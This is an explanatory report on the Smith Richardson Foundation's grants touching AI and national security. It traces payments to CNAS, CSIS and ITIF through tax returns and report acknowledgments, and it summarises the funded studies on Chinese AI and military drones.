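# Smith Richardson Foundation grants for research on AI and national security

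## The foundation and how its international security program gives money

The Smith Richardson Foundation is an American private foundation, a type of charity that usually has one main source of money and makes grants from its invested assets. It funds public policy research at think tanks and universities. Some of that research concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and national security, but the foundation has no AI program, and its public records describe some grants in more detail than others. Working out what it has spent on the subject therefore requires knowing how it sorts, approves and reports its grants.

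H. Smith Richardson and his wife, Grace Jones Richardson, set up the foundation in 1935. Their money came from the Vick Chemical Company, the North Carolina maker of Vicks VapoRub, which Richardson's father, Lunsford, had founded. According to NCpedia's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, the younger Richardson became president of the company when his father died in 1919 and led it until 1957. Procter & Gamble bought the family firm, by then called Richardson-Vicks, in 1985, according to the Smith Richardson Foundation's *Our Mission and History*. The foundation's early grants supported judicial reform in North Carolina and anticommunist organizations, and it later established the Center for Creative Leadership, which studies and teaches leadership.

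The foundation's current mission is to contribute to public debates and address policy challenges facing the United States, including how the country competes abroad. It gives most of its money through two programs. The International Security and Foreign Policy Program (the international security program) funds research on national security and foreign policy, and the Domestic Public Policy Program funds research on issues such as schooling, taxes and social mobility. A small amount also goes to local charities, mostly in North Carolina and Connecticut, where the foundation has its offices.

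Peter L. Richardson chairs the trustees, and Marin Strmecki is president and director of programs. In the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, Richardson was still both chairman and president in 2023, and the 2024 return lists Strmecki as president. Strmecki was already director of programs in the Smith Richardson Foundation's *Annual Report 2009* (2009), which also lists a separate body of governors, including the former national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and the former CIA director R. James Woolsey. The three senior program officers in the 2024 return are Allan Song, Christopher Griffin and Mark Steinmeyer. Steinmeyer handles only the domestic program, so Song and Griffin presumably handle international security, where Song was already working in 2009.

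At the end of 2024 the foundation held about $558 million in assets. It made 282 grants that year, worth $22.9 million, an average of roughly $81,000 each, according to Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation Inc*, a directory profile drawn from the tax return. Some sources put the foundation's 2024 giving at $29.5 million, but that figure is its charitable disbursements, which include the cost of running its programs as well as grants. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. The foundation's minimum for 2024 was $26.9 million, which it met only by counting program costs as well as grants.

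After subtracting its debts and outside investors' money, the foundation had $429 million in 2009 and $516 million in 2024. Its reported total assets fell by about $74 million from $632 million in 2009, but the 2009 total included $185 million that belonged to outside investors in funds that the foundation consolidated into its accounts.

Grantable's $22.9 million figure combines both programs, the fellowships, and the local charities without a breakdown. In 2009, the international security program, including its fellowships and training seminars, accounted for $12.9 million of $20.2 million, or a little under two-thirds, based on adding up the individual entries in that year's annual report. That proportion may have changed since.

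### What the international security program is for

On its home page, the Smith Richardson Foundation describes the purpose of its international security program as helping American policymakers and experts find workable approaches to national security and foreign affairs. It stated this purpose in the same words in 2009, but has since changed the list of problems that follows.

The grant directory Granted has a 2026 copy of the foundation's current program text. In it, the foundation distinguishes traditional security challenges, such as great power competition, from new ones, such as "disruptive technologies." The foundation still supports work on Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. It also wants research on how to respond to what it calls an emerging alignment of adversaries (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) and how to reshape American political, military and economic power to cope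 with them.

This text does not mention AI. The word appears several times in Granted's listing, but only where the directory advertises its own software for drafting proposals. The foundation does not define "disruptive technologies" or give examples, so the phrase covers AI along with anything else a program officer would call disruptive. Evidence that a grant funded AI research therefore has to come from the individual project, not from the fact that the program funded it.

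In the 2009 text, the foundation began with regions of persistent low-intensity conflict and the financial crisis, then moved on to great and regional powers, which at the time included India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It asked for work on terrorism, proliferation, public diplomacy and the stabilization of countries after war. It treated technology as background, saying that new technologies had opened new areas of competition between states and strengthened non-state actors. Cyber conflict was the only technological subject it singled out. An undated version on Grantable's *Smith Richardson Foundation- International Security & Foreign Policy Grant* focuses on turmoil in the Middle East, tension in East Asia and the financial crisis, and probably dates from between the two.

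Since then, the foundation has removed India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and terrorism from the program's description. It used to present China and Russia as great powers whose internal politics and strategies deserved study, but now groups them with Iran and North Korea as adversaries. Technology, previously a background condition, is now the leading example of a new threat, and cyber conflict is no longer mentioned separately. The new description makes it much clearer where an AI project could fit, though these changes don't show that AI prompted the rewording.

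The 2009 grants followed the program's stated priorities for that year, and Afghanistan and Pakistan recur throughout the list. The Cyber Conflict Studies Association received $234,845 for a research program, led by James Mulvenon, on how concepts such as deterrence and escalation apply to cyber conflict. The United States Cyber Consequences Unit received $75,000 for a book on the economic and strategic risks of cyberattacks, and the University of California, San Diego, received $62,500 for a book on China's innovation in military technology. None of the grants was for an AI project. The closest was a domestic program grant of $242,775 to the University of Pennsylvania to test whether a statistical model could reduce violent crime by predicting which people on parole or probation were most likely to offend again.

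### From concept paper to board decision

Both programs use the same application guidelines, which Granted also reproduces. An applicant first sends a concept paper of no more than six pages, with a one-page data sheet giving the estimated amount, the dates and the investigators' names. (The template in the same guidelines sets a limit of five pages, as the foundation did in 2009, so one of the two limits is presumably out of date.) The paper must describe the policy issue, what the project would add to existing research, the people who would do the work, the research plan, the timeline and the budget. It must also name the products, such as a book or a series of reports, so each project grant, which funds one described piece of research, should have left something that a person tracing the grant years later can look for.

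The staff read the concept paper and, if they think it worth pursuing, invite a full proposal. The clearest account of the next steps is Mark Steinmeyer's description of the domestic program, in written answers for the American Economic Association. In that program, three outside experts review each full proposal, typically one who knows the subject, one who knows the methods and one with a policy background, and the applicant replies to their comments. The program officer and the director of programs then decide whether to put the project before the board, which meets three times a year. The board reads the proposal, the reviews and the reply, and makes the final decision. Occasionally it turns a project down but asks the staff to help the applicant improve it, for instance with a larger sample or another source of data.

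The international security program probably works in much the same way, since Strmecki directs both programs and they share the same guidelines. However, Steinmeyer's account is the only source for the use of three outside reviewers.

The board decides on requests above $50,000 and on all multiyear grants. The foundation considers requests for $50,000 or less as they arrive, so small grants are quicker to get.

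Anyone eligible may send a concept paper, but the foundation warned in 2009 that it had to reject the vast majority of unsolicited requests. Steinmeyer wrote that most of the proposals his program funds come about through networking, and that he finds new work at conferences and on mailing lists instead of issuing formal calls. If his colleagues in international security work similarly, AI projects will tend to come from institutions they already know.

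Steinmeyer also said that the foundation judges every proposal on its relevance to policy and often declines well-designed studies because they are not relevant enough. That would count against most technical research on AI. A study of how AI might alter the military balance with China could easily meet this standard, but applicants proposing to study how to train a better model would have to explain how policymakers could use the result. The foundation's 2009 procedures excluded research in the physical sciences. They did not mention computer science, but the current guidelines describe the grants as being for research and writing on public policy, which also suggests that technical AI research would be at a disadvantage.

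### The two fellowship competitions

Younger scholars have their own way in, through two annual competitions that the international security program runs.

The Strategy and Policy Fellows Program funds book projects. The foundation awards at least three grants of $60,000 each, and the 2026 round closed on June 22, according to the University at Albany's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, a notice to the university's researchers. The program is for junior or adjunct faculty, research associates and postdoctoral researchers. There is no age limit, but people who earned their doctorates within the past seven years have priority. Applicants must hold a Ph.D. by the deadline, and a law degree or an MBA is not a substitute, according to the University of New Mexico's *Strategy and Policy Fellows Program*. They also need sponsorship from an American university, think tank or similar organization. The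 book must have a single author and cannot be an edited volume or a collection of old articles. Applicants submit the full application at once, without a concept paper first.

The competition looks like the successor to a Junior Faculty Research Grant Program, which made four awards for books in the foundation's 2009 annual report. Each was worth $60,000, and the amount has not risen in the seventeen years since. One went to Jonathan Reed Winkler of Wright State University for a history of information technology in American foreign policy, so the foundation funded a book about technology under this heading well before "disruptive technologies" entered the program's description.

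The World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship, which began in 2008, supports doctoral dissertation research, chiefly by paying for field work, archival visits and language training. Applicants must be full-time doctoral students at an American university who have finished their coursework and passed their qualifying examinations, according to the University at Buffalo's *World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*. That page still lists the old amount, $7,500. Granted lists the award at $10,000 for the round that closed on October 6, 2026, and notes that applicants need not be US citizens. The foundation makes up to twenty awards a year.

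Here too the foundation prefers research that could inform American policy debates to dissertations "principally focused on abstract theory", as quoted in MIT Political Science's *PhD student Daniel Cebul receives World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship*. Cebul's winning project is about ambiguity in the signals states send one another during crises. Both competitions cover broad fields such as international security and diplomatic history, and neither sets AI as a theme. A fellow could still write about AI, but only the title of the book or dissertation would show it.

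### Three kinds of record

A grant can leave traces in three places, and each preserves different facts about it.

The foundation's grant list, which it has published in annual reports and on a page of past grants, is the best source for what a project was about. A typical entry in the 2009 list includes the recipient, its city, the project's title, the amount, the researchers' names, a few sentences on what they will do and, in most cases, the form the findings will take. The entries describe plans and were written before the work was finished, so a book listed there may have come out under another title or not at all.

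The amounts in the foundation's list of 2009 grants add up to $20.2 million, the total it reported paying in grants that year. It awarded only $15.8 million in new grants in 2009, so some of the entries must involve money it had committed earlier. An AI grant listed under a given year may likewise result from a decision made a year or two before.

Form 990-PF is the yearly public tax return of a US private foundation. It must list the recipient, amount and stated purpose of each grant, which makes it the strongest evidence that a grant was paid. It is much weaker evidence of what the money was for. The 2024 return repeatedly gives "general operating support" as the purpose, which ordinarily means money that a recipient may spend on any of its work. The foundation probably uses the phrase for all its grants, including project grants, because its application process is built around individual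 projects. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also received at least five separate grants with that label in 2024, of $20,000, $60,000, $78,000, $200,000 and $270,000. A funder that simply wanted to support the institute would have little reason to split the money this way. The $60,000 grant matches the value of a Strategy and Policy award, but the return gives no project title that would confirm it is one.

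The last trace is the acknowledgment in a report or book, where the recipient names who paid for the work. It is the only one of the three attached to the published result, so it can settle whether the foundation supported a particular study of AI. It usually leaves out the amount, and when an author thanks several funders together, it may be unclear whether the foundation paid for the study itself or for the wider program that produced it. Finding the amount requires matching the report to the same project in a grant list, or at least to a payment to the same institution in a tax return from about the right year. A tax-return match is much less certain when the institution received several payments that year.

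## Recipients and amounts in the grant lists and tax filings

The Smith Richardson Foundation awarded American University $49,998 in December 2017. This appears to be its only award for research on new technology since 2017 with both a public title and a public amount. The foundation has paid far more to think tanks that study AI among other subjects. Between 2020 and 2024 it paid $2.1 million to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense and foreign policy think tank. Its tax returns do not show which projects that money paid for, so all, some or none of it may have gone to AI.

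### Awards with a known subject

The foundation's own grant lists would be the best source, but the latest annual report found in searches is from 2009, and the page of past grants could not be found. For 2017 to 2026, information about individual projects comes from the recipients. The foundation may have made AI grants in any of those years that only its own lists would show.

American University's *December Awards Overview* (2017), from the office that handles the university's outside research funding, lists a Smith Richardson Foundation award to Audrey Cronin of the School of International Service for a project called "New Technologies and the Future of Security." The entry has no description, and the title is broad enough to include AI but does not name it, so the grant is documented as funding research on emerging technology and only possibly on AI.

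The amount is two dollars below the $50,000 limit for small grants, which suggests that Cronin kept the request under the limit to use the quicker route. The university recorded the award in December 2017, but the foundation may have paid it in 2018. ProPublica has the foundation's tax returns for both years, but only as downloadable documents, without the summary figures it extracts for 2019 onward.

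Two think tanks have named the foundation as a supporter of research on Chinese technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) received support to assess how innovative Chinese industries are, and AI was one of the sectors it chose, according to its report *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024). Smith Richardson was also the primary funder of a study of Chinese innovation by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026). Neither think tank gives an amount in its acknowledgment. Any total for ITIF would cover the whole assessment, not just the AI report.

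| Year | Recipient | Project | Amount | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | American University | "New Technologies and the Future of Security" | $49,998 | The university's list of awards |
| 2024 (publication) | ITIF | Assessment of innovation in Chinese industries, including AI | Unknown | Acknowledgment |
| 2026 (publication) | CSIS | Study of Chinese innovation | Unknown | Acknowledgment |

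The years for ITIF and CSIS are when the reports came out, and the foundation probably approved the money at least a year earlier. The table leaves out William Crumpler's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI*, part of a CSIS series that received general support from the foundation and five other funders.

None of the public fellowship titles mentions AI. Three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won dissertation fellowships in 2022, according to the MIT Department of Political Science's *PhD Students Nicholas Blanchette, Wenyan Deng and Raymond Wang awarded World Politics Statecraft Fellowships*. Blanchette's project, on how states signal advanced military capabilities, is the closest to AI, but its title does not mention any particular technology. Deng's is about trade policy among authoritarian regimes, and Wang's is about how rising powers try to shape the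 international order.

Other fellows may have written about AI, but the dissertation fellowships involve little money. Even if the foundation made the maximum of twenty $10,000 awards, all for dissertations on AI, the total would be $200,000 a year, less than 1 percent of what the foundation gave in 2024.

### Payments to the Center for a New American Security

The tax returns include much larger sums. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a profile of the think tank's funders drawn from tax filings, counts 13 Smith Richardson grants between 2020 and 2024, worth $2,122,946 in total. The foundation is the second-largest of the 32 funders in the profile and gave about 17 percent of their combined $12.2 million from 2019 to 2024. The profile covers only donors that report their grants to the Internal Revenue Service, so it leaves out any money the think tank received directly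 from companies, governments or individuals.

| Year | Smith Richardson payments to CNAS | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No breakdown | $250,000 |
| 2015 | No breakdown | $500,315 |
| 2020–2022 | Eight payments, no breakdown | $1,098,191 |
| 2023 | $200,000 and $169,103 | $369,103 |
| 2024 | $250,000, $205,652 and $200,000 | $655,652 |

The figure for 2020 to 2022 is Grantable's total minus the five later payments. It could include a payment of up to $25,000 that belongs in the 2023 row, because Grantable itemizes only the thirty most recent grants to CNAS from all funders, and that list ends partway through 2023, at grants of $25,000.

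The totals for 2014 and 2015 come from a wiki page, Powerbase's *Smith Richardson Foundation*, so they deserve less confidence. These sources have no data on payments to CNAS between 2015 and 2020, which does not mean that the foundation stopped paying it.

ProPublica extracts the foundation's yearly totals from its Form 990-PF returns but not the list of recipients, so the figures for payments since 2020 come from Grantable's reading of the forms. That reading is probably accurate, since Grantable's figures for the foundation's total assets in 2022, 2023 and 2024 match ProPublica's to the dollar. Anyone relying on a particular payment can check it in the full returns, which are available for download.

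One of the grant directory GrantExec's two profiles of the foundation dates all three of its returns a year late. For example, the assets it lists for 2023 are those the foundation reported for 2022. The foundation gave about $115.6 million from 2020 to 2024, based on that profile's totals with the dates corrected, the 2023 total from GrantExec's other profile, and the 2024 total from Grantable. CNAS received 1.8 percent of that amount.

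Payments to CNAS rose by 78 percent between 2023 and 2024, but older figures suggest that the increase is weak evidence of growing interest in AI. CNAS was already a major recipient years before the current AI boom, and its yearly total has moved up and down by hundreds of thousands of dollars. If Powerbase is right, payments also doubled between 2014 and 2015, and the 2015 total was higher than the one for 2023.

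### Why the returns cannot identify AI grants

The foundation listed the purpose of all five of its payments to CNAS in 2023 and 2024 as "general operating support." The label probably covers project grants too, as the foundation's payments to universities also suggest.

In 2022 the foundation used the same words for $404,355 to Stanford University, $388,089 to the RAND Corporation and $350,000 to Brown University, according to GrantExec. A policy foundation has little reason to help Stanford with its running costs, and $404,355 looks like the total of a project budget, as do two of the CNAS payments, $205,652 and $169,103. But the foundation also used the phrase for $50,000 to the Adam J. Lewis Academy in Bridgeport, Connecticut, which may well have been ordinary operating support. The phrase therefore can't be used to tell project grants from operating support.

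The phrase has already misled Kindora, a directory that profiles funders for people seeking grants. Kindora noticed how often it appears and inferred that the Smith Richardson Foundation favors "institution-level capacity rather than one-off projects." But the foundation says on its home page that its international security program is committed to "supporting projects."

Comparing the Smith Richardson Foundation's 2009 tax return, which ProPublica has, with the foundation's published list of awards for that year would settle the point. The list includes $234,845 for the Cyber Conflict Studies Association's research on cyber conflict. If the foundation called that payment "general operating support" in its return, it was using the phrase for project grants. A later grant list would allow the same comparison for CNAS, and would probably also include the project titles.

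The returns also make it hard to count awards, since an award paid over several years appears in several returns. CNAS received $200,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, which could be two halves of a $400,000 award or two unrelated grants. The matching amounts are only weak evidence of a single award, since $200,000 is a common figure for this foundation, which also paid that sum to Tulane University and to the American Enterprise Institute in 2024. The 13 grants that Grantable counts are therefore 13 payments, possibly for fewer projects.

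The 2024 payments show how little the returns can establish about AI. The foundation paid CNAS $655,652 that year. If none of the three payments was for AI, the amount that went to AI work was $0, and if all three were, it was $655,652. On the return alone, both are possible. If each payment covered one project that was either entirely about AI or not about it at all, the total would have to be one of eight figures:

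- $0, if no payment was for AI
- $200,000, $205,652 or $250,000, if one was
- $405,652, $450,000 or $455,652, if two were
- $655,652, if all three were

Real projects may be only partly about AI. For example, a study of the military balance with China might have one chapter on AI, and then any amount in the range would be possible.

The upper figure is about 3 percent of the $22.9 million the foundation gave in 2024. The international security program's total for that year is unknown. If the program accounted for a little under two-thirds of the foundation's giving, as it did in 2009, it gave about $14.6 million, and the upper figure would be about 4.5 percent of that.

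The amount that went to AI is probably well below the maximum. The program's priorities extend well beyond technology, and CNAS does a lot of work unrelated to AI. In the same two years, the Foundation to Promote Open Society paid CNAS about $250,000 for research and meetings on the needs of Afghans after the American withdrawal, and a similar sum for a study of democracy and human rights in South Asia. All three Smith Richardson payments could have gone to AI, but a funder with such broad interests would be unlikely to spend its whole CNAS budget for the year on one technology.

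The foundation's other large recipients in 2022 included RAND, Stanford and the Atlantic Council, which each received at least $250,000. All three publish research on AI, but no record links the payments to that research. The foundation certainly supported the CSIS study of Chinese innovation, but the payment for it is also hard to identify. GrantExec lists $267,300 to CSIS for 2022 and Kindora lists $300,000, and CSIS works on so many subjects that either sum could have been for something else.

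### Funders that name AI in their grants to the same think tank

Other foundations describe the purpose of their grants more fully, so readers can see what they wanted CNAS to do. The most important of these for AI is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, followed by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The yearly payments below come from Grantable's profile of CNAS.

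| Funder | Year | Stated purpose | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | 2023 | AI policy and governance | $1,533,869 |
| Good Ventures | 2024 | AI policy and governance | $1,918,660 |
| Carnegie Corporation | 2023 | Talks among nuclear-armed states on AI and international security | $100,000 |
| Carnegie Corporation | 2024 | US–China competition in emerging technologies | $505,000 |
| Carnegie Corporation | 2024 | US–China economic relations and US quantum technology strategy | $112,500 |
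| Smith Richardson | 2023 | General operating support (two payments) | $369,103 |
| Smith Richardson | 2024 | General operating support (three payments) | $655,652 |

Good Ventures paid CNAS $3,452,529 in 2023 and 2024, all of it for AI policy and governance. The Smith Richardson Foundation paid CNAS $1,024,755 in total over the same two years. Even if CNAS spent all of the Smith Richardson money on AI, Good Ventures gave more than three times as much for that work, so Smith Richardson was not the main source of foundation money for AI work at CNAS in those years.

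According to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security*, the award was $5,149,398 over three years, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its giving. The two payments leave $1,696,869, close to a third of the award, so a final payment probably fell in 2025, after the period that Grantable covers. Adding the award to the payments would count the same money twice, and comparing the full award with Smith Richardson's payments for a single year would exaggerate the gap between the two funders.

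Carnegie paid CNAS less than Smith Richardson did in 2023 and 2024, $717,500 in all, but the purpose of each payment is clear. Only the $100,000 payment names AI. It was for Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. The $505,000 for competition in emerging technologies may include AI, but Carnegie's short description does not say so, and it belongs in the same category as Cronin's award at American University. (Founders Pledge, a much smaller funder of CNAS, named a project on autonomous incidents in 2023.)

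Carnegie's money can also be traced from award to payment. In *Center for a New American Security*, Carnegie Corporation of New York lists the Track II project with a date of September 2, 2021, and a term of 18 months. The tax filing uses the same wording, so the $100,000 that Grantable lists under 2023 almost certainly belongs to that 2021 award. Carnegie's entry for the quantum grant divides the work into a study of how to resume economic negotiations with China and a case study of quantum technology, so only part of the $112,500 was for research on technology.

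## What grantees' reports say about who paid for them

Acknowledgments in grantees' reports show which studies the Smith Richardson Foundation supported, information its tax returns don't provide. Two of these studies, CSIS's *Smart Money on Chinese Advances in AI* (2019) and ITIF's 2024 report on Chinese innovation in AI, are about AI itself. The others are about Chinese technology in general or drones, and only a small part of each covers AI. CNAS has published a lot on AI, but its only confirmed acknowledgments of the foundation are in work on drones.

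### The CSIS study of AI in China

Crumpler and William Carter published *Smart Money* in September 2019, when American policymakers were already talking about an AI race with China. They wanted to know what China was trying to achieve, whether it was really innovating, and how the United States should respond. They collected figures on research, startups and the adoption of AI in China and in Western economies. Because Chinese statistics are hard to interpret, they also made four trips to China over 18 months to visit facilities and interview engineers, investors and officials.

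In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government set out to lead the world in basic research and applied products, build an industry that dominates global markets, and make traditional industries more efficient. Crumpler and Carter found uneven progress. China published more AI papers than the United States, but scored 236 to America's 465 on a measure of how often other researchers cite a country's work. In 2018, a quarter of the authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were born in China, but fewer than a third of them worked or studied there. Nearly 90 percent of the Chinese manufacturers in one survey were still in the early stages of digitization, which limited what AI could do for them.

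Crumpler and Carter's comparison of public spending is less convincing. They compare less than $5 billion in US government spending on AI research in 2019 with $15 billion from Shanghai and $16 billion from Tianjin. But the two cities' money was for their AI industries as a whole and covered ten years, or about $3.1 billion a year combined. Other governments in China were spending too, and China may well have been ahead, but these figures don't show that. Crumpler and Carter also describe the 2017 plan as guidance to private companies rather than old-fashioned state planning. For this they rely heavily on Chinese officials, who had reason to play down the state's role.

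They advised the United States to stop treating AI as a zero-sum contest. They wanted it to act against the theft of intellectual property but otherwise keep research open, and to spend more on its own scientists and infrastructure. They criticized the first Trump administration for endorsing these aims in an executive order while proposing cuts to science budgets and restricting visas for skilled people.

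Crumpler and Carter thank the Japan External Trade Organization, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft, the General Electric Foundation and the Smith Richardson Foundation. All six gave general support to the China Innovation Policy Series, which CSIS began in 2016 and which covered six industries, including AI. The Smith Richardson Foundation's share of the series' funding is unknown, as is the share spent on the AI report. The acknowledgment proves that the foundation helped pay for a program that produced a study of AI, but not that it made a grant for AI.

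### Chinese technology and international power

CSIS also planned for the series to examine how technology adds to China's international power, including through technical standards and cooperation between civilian and military industry. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026) has a chapter on each of these subjects. It probably grew out of the same project, since Scott Kennedy holds the CSIS chair that managed the series and describes the report as the product of eight years of work. The foundation's role is much clearer here, because Kennedy credits it with the "primary funding." He adds that parts of the report draw on related projects that CSIS paid for from general funds.

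Kennedy sorts Chinese industries by whether they have succeeded and whether they have disrupted the global market. Electric vehicles have done both, while pharmaceuticals have advanced without disrupting the global market. Commercial aircraft have done neither. Advanced semiconductors have also fallen short, but the subsidies behind them may still distort the world market. Kennedy expects this mixed record to continue because it comes from lasting features of the Chinese economy, such as support for state-owned companies and an inefficient financial system.

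Kennedy discusses AI mainly as part of military-civil fusion, China's policy of using commercial technology to strengthen its armed forces. He concludes that the policy has probably not improved Chinese weapons very much overall, partly because the military and private companies distrust each other. But he thinks private companies have probably helped the armed forces a good deal with a few technologies that have both civilian and military uses, including drones, satellites, reusable rockets and AI.

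Kennedy recommends "calibrated coupling," in which the United States adjusts its ties with China industry by industry instead of cutting them across the board. It would fine-tune its limits on technology transfer to deal with military-civil fusion. It would also stay open to Chinese participation in technical standards because, by his account, the worst threats to the international system came when Washington tried to shut Chinese firms out and they turned to alternative standards. He bases much of this on anonymous interviews with executives and officials, so readers cannot check that part of the evidence.

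Here the foundation paid for research that covers AI, but it would be wrong to count the whole grant as AI funding.

### Drone research at CNAS

The clearest acknowledgment at CNAS is in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), where Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the think tank's defense program, thanks the Smith Richardson Foundation and no other funder. The study examines whether drones revolutionized warfare in Ukraine.

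She argues that they had not. Drones had changed the battlefield, but humans still flew most of them, they were not broadly networked, and most were too small to have more than local effects. Their most important job was finding targets for artillery, whose firepower they could not match. Racing drones that a pilot steers into a target through an onboard camera had about six times the range of the most advanced antitank weapons, but they carried small explosives and needed skilled pilots. Neither side gained a decisive edge, because much of the technology was commercial and each side could quickly copy the other.

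Pettyjohn drew on think tank studies, news reports, social media videos, and interviews with American and NATO officials and other experts, but did no field research in Ukraine. Because almost all of the videos show successful strikes, she uses them as evidence that a type of drone was in use, not of how often it worked.

The study is best described as drone research with some bearing on AI. Both armies claimed to use AI to help drones hit their targets, but Pettyjohn judged that the real use was probably limited, though she thought more autonomous and better connected drones might eventually revolutionize war. Her evidence ends in September 2023, so the study is a poor guide to what autonomous drones can do now.

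It was one part of a larger project on drones and competition with China. The companion report, CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), deals with a possible war over Taiwan and comes closer to AI because Pettyjohn and her co-authors recommend that the United States buy attack drones with simple autonomy to overwhelm the Chinese navy's air defenses. CNAS's web page for the report names no funder. The foundation probably paid for this report too, since it supported the other half of the project. CNAS (2024) announced in September that it had also published the project's data on drone sales between countries.

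The foundation's interest in the subject goes back further. Kelley Sayler thanks it in an earlier CNAS guide to drones, probably from 2015, and CNAS's website on the spread of drones, *Proliferated Drones*, also thanks it. In that project, CNAS urged the United States to reform its export controls, state how it would respond to hostile acts by other countries' drones, and make clear what uses of drones it considered appropriate. *Swarms over the Strait*, published nine years later, also discusses export controls. The payments to CNAS that Powerbase lists for 2015 may include money for *Proliferated Drones*, and one of the two payments in 2023 may have been for *Swarms over the Strait*, but no public document links a payment to either.

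### CNAS work on AI with other funders or none

The best-known CNAS studies of military AI cannot be traced to the foundation's grants. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, an early account of how the Chinese military planned to use AI, thanks editors and reviewers but no funder. CNAS may have paid for the study from general funds, and the foundation was probably among its donors at the time, but nothing links the foundation to this study in particular. The web page for CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) lists no funder either. In a more recent report from CNAS's technology program, the author thanks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which recommended the Good Ventures grant for AI policy.

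It is harder to tell whether the foundation helped pay for *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2025), which examines how American forces can defend themselves against drones. The report recommends using AI to process sensor data and speed up decisions about which drones to shoot down. It credits general support to the CNAS defense program and help from the company Obviant with the budget analysis. The foundation had supported Pettyjohn's earlier drone research and made three payments to CNAS the year before, so some of its money could have gone into this report. But those payments may have been for other projects, and the defense program may have had several other general donors.

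In a September report on the modern battlefield, CSIS (2025) credits general support and states that no direct sponsorship contributed to the work. This rules out a project grant from Smith Richardson or any other funder, but the foundation may have been one of the general donors.

### A grant that can be followed to its report

Better records make it easier to match a grant to a report, as one grant to CNAS for AI research shows. According to *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*, by Founders Pledge, the charity gave CNAS $156,770 to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. A tax filing for 2024 lists $156,774. In November 2025 CNAS published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report on the same subject by Egan, Michaels and Withers, who thank Founders Pledge and no other funder.

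The authors do not identify the grant, and Founders Pledge does not name the report on its page. It had also funded CNAS before, for work on an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement," so the thanks could in principle refer to older money. The contents make that unlikely:

| Topic Founders Pledge expected CNAS to explore | What Egan and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Stronger protections for whistleblowers at AI companies | A bill in Congress to protect them |
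| A possible safety review board | A way to review AI incidents afterward and learn from them |
| Adapting existing crisis plans to AI | Bringing AI companies into updates of federal plans for responding to cyber incidents |
| Cooperation between government and companies in containing incidents | Regular exercises that include both |

The report's broader structure also matches the weaknesses Founders Pledge listed, which were in detecting threats, preparing for them and responding to them. Egan and colleagues want the government to improve its awareness of new AI capabilities, its ability to change policy quickly and its response to incidents. The earlier project was about an international agreement, and only a small part of the report overlaps with that, mainly the advice to discuss incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The report almost certainly came from the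 $156,770 grant.

Anyone can therefore find out what Founders Pledge wanted, what it paid, and what CNAS wrote. Only Pettyjohn's acknowledgment connects the Smith Richardson Foundation to her study of Ukraine. Without a description of the grant, readers can't tell how much the foundation paid or whether it had asked about AI.

### When part of the money has no name

Many acknowledgments fall between these two. Masao Dahlgren wrote CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* after two private roundtables in the summer of 2024. The paper credits the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, and general support to the CSIS Missile Defense Project.

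Dahlgren argues that limits on releasing open foundation models could hurt the Pentagon. These are general-purpose AI models whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify them. Several companies could compete to maintain a military system built on an open model, whereas a closed model could tie the Pentagon to a single supplier. He compares this to an Army aircraft program that turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bid did not give the Army full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. Open models could also run on the Pentagon's own computers and be easier to adapt to specialized uses. Dahlgren calls his evidence preliminary and mostly recommends that the Pentagon gather more by comparing open and closed models, studying competition in the industry, and recording where it uses open models itself.

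CSIS named Omidyar as a funder but did not name the general supporters of the Missile Defense Project, who might include the Smith Richardson Foundation or a defense contractor. It also did not state how much of the money came from Omidyar and how much from general support. Kennedy's description of the Smith Richardson Foundation's support as "primary" is more helpful, because readers at least know who paid for most of his work.

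### Whether donors shape the conclusions

People often worry that donors decide what think tanks study, and sometimes donors do so openly. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI chose the winners of its call for research proposals on AI's economic and social effects. The winners included the American Enterprise Institute, which also receives money from the Smith Richardson Foundation. OpenAI has a large commercial stake in how governments answer questions about AI's effects.

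The Smith Richardson Foundation has no comparable product to sell, and applicants propose their own projects. But it publishes its priorities, and its staff and board choose which projects to fund, so it can influence what researchers study without editing their drafts.

Think tanks answer concerns about donor influence with policies on independence. CNAS states in its reports that it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its work, and it lists its donors on its website every year. It said much the same in its earlier drone project and disclosed that it received money from some of the organizations it discussed. CSIS takes no positions of its own and attributes all views to the authors. These policies are useful, but they are the think tanks' descriptions of themselves, and CNAS prints nearly the same paragraph in each report, whoever funded it. More importantly, editorial control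 begins only once a project exists, so it doesn't help a project that no donor wanted to fund.

The work at CNAS fits this concern. CNAS used Founders Pledge's money to study AI accidents and loss of control, and the Smith Richardson Foundation's money to study drones and war between major powers. Each subject was close to its funder's stated interests. But CNAS may have chosen the subjects before it sought the funding, since a sensible researcher takes an idea to the donor most likely to pay for it. The topics on Founders Pledge's page may even have come from CNAS's own proposal. CNAS also described the problem differently from Founders Pledge, which wrote about misaligned AI and existential threats. Egan and colleagues presented preparedness as a way to protect American leadership in AI, an argument better suited to the Trump administration.

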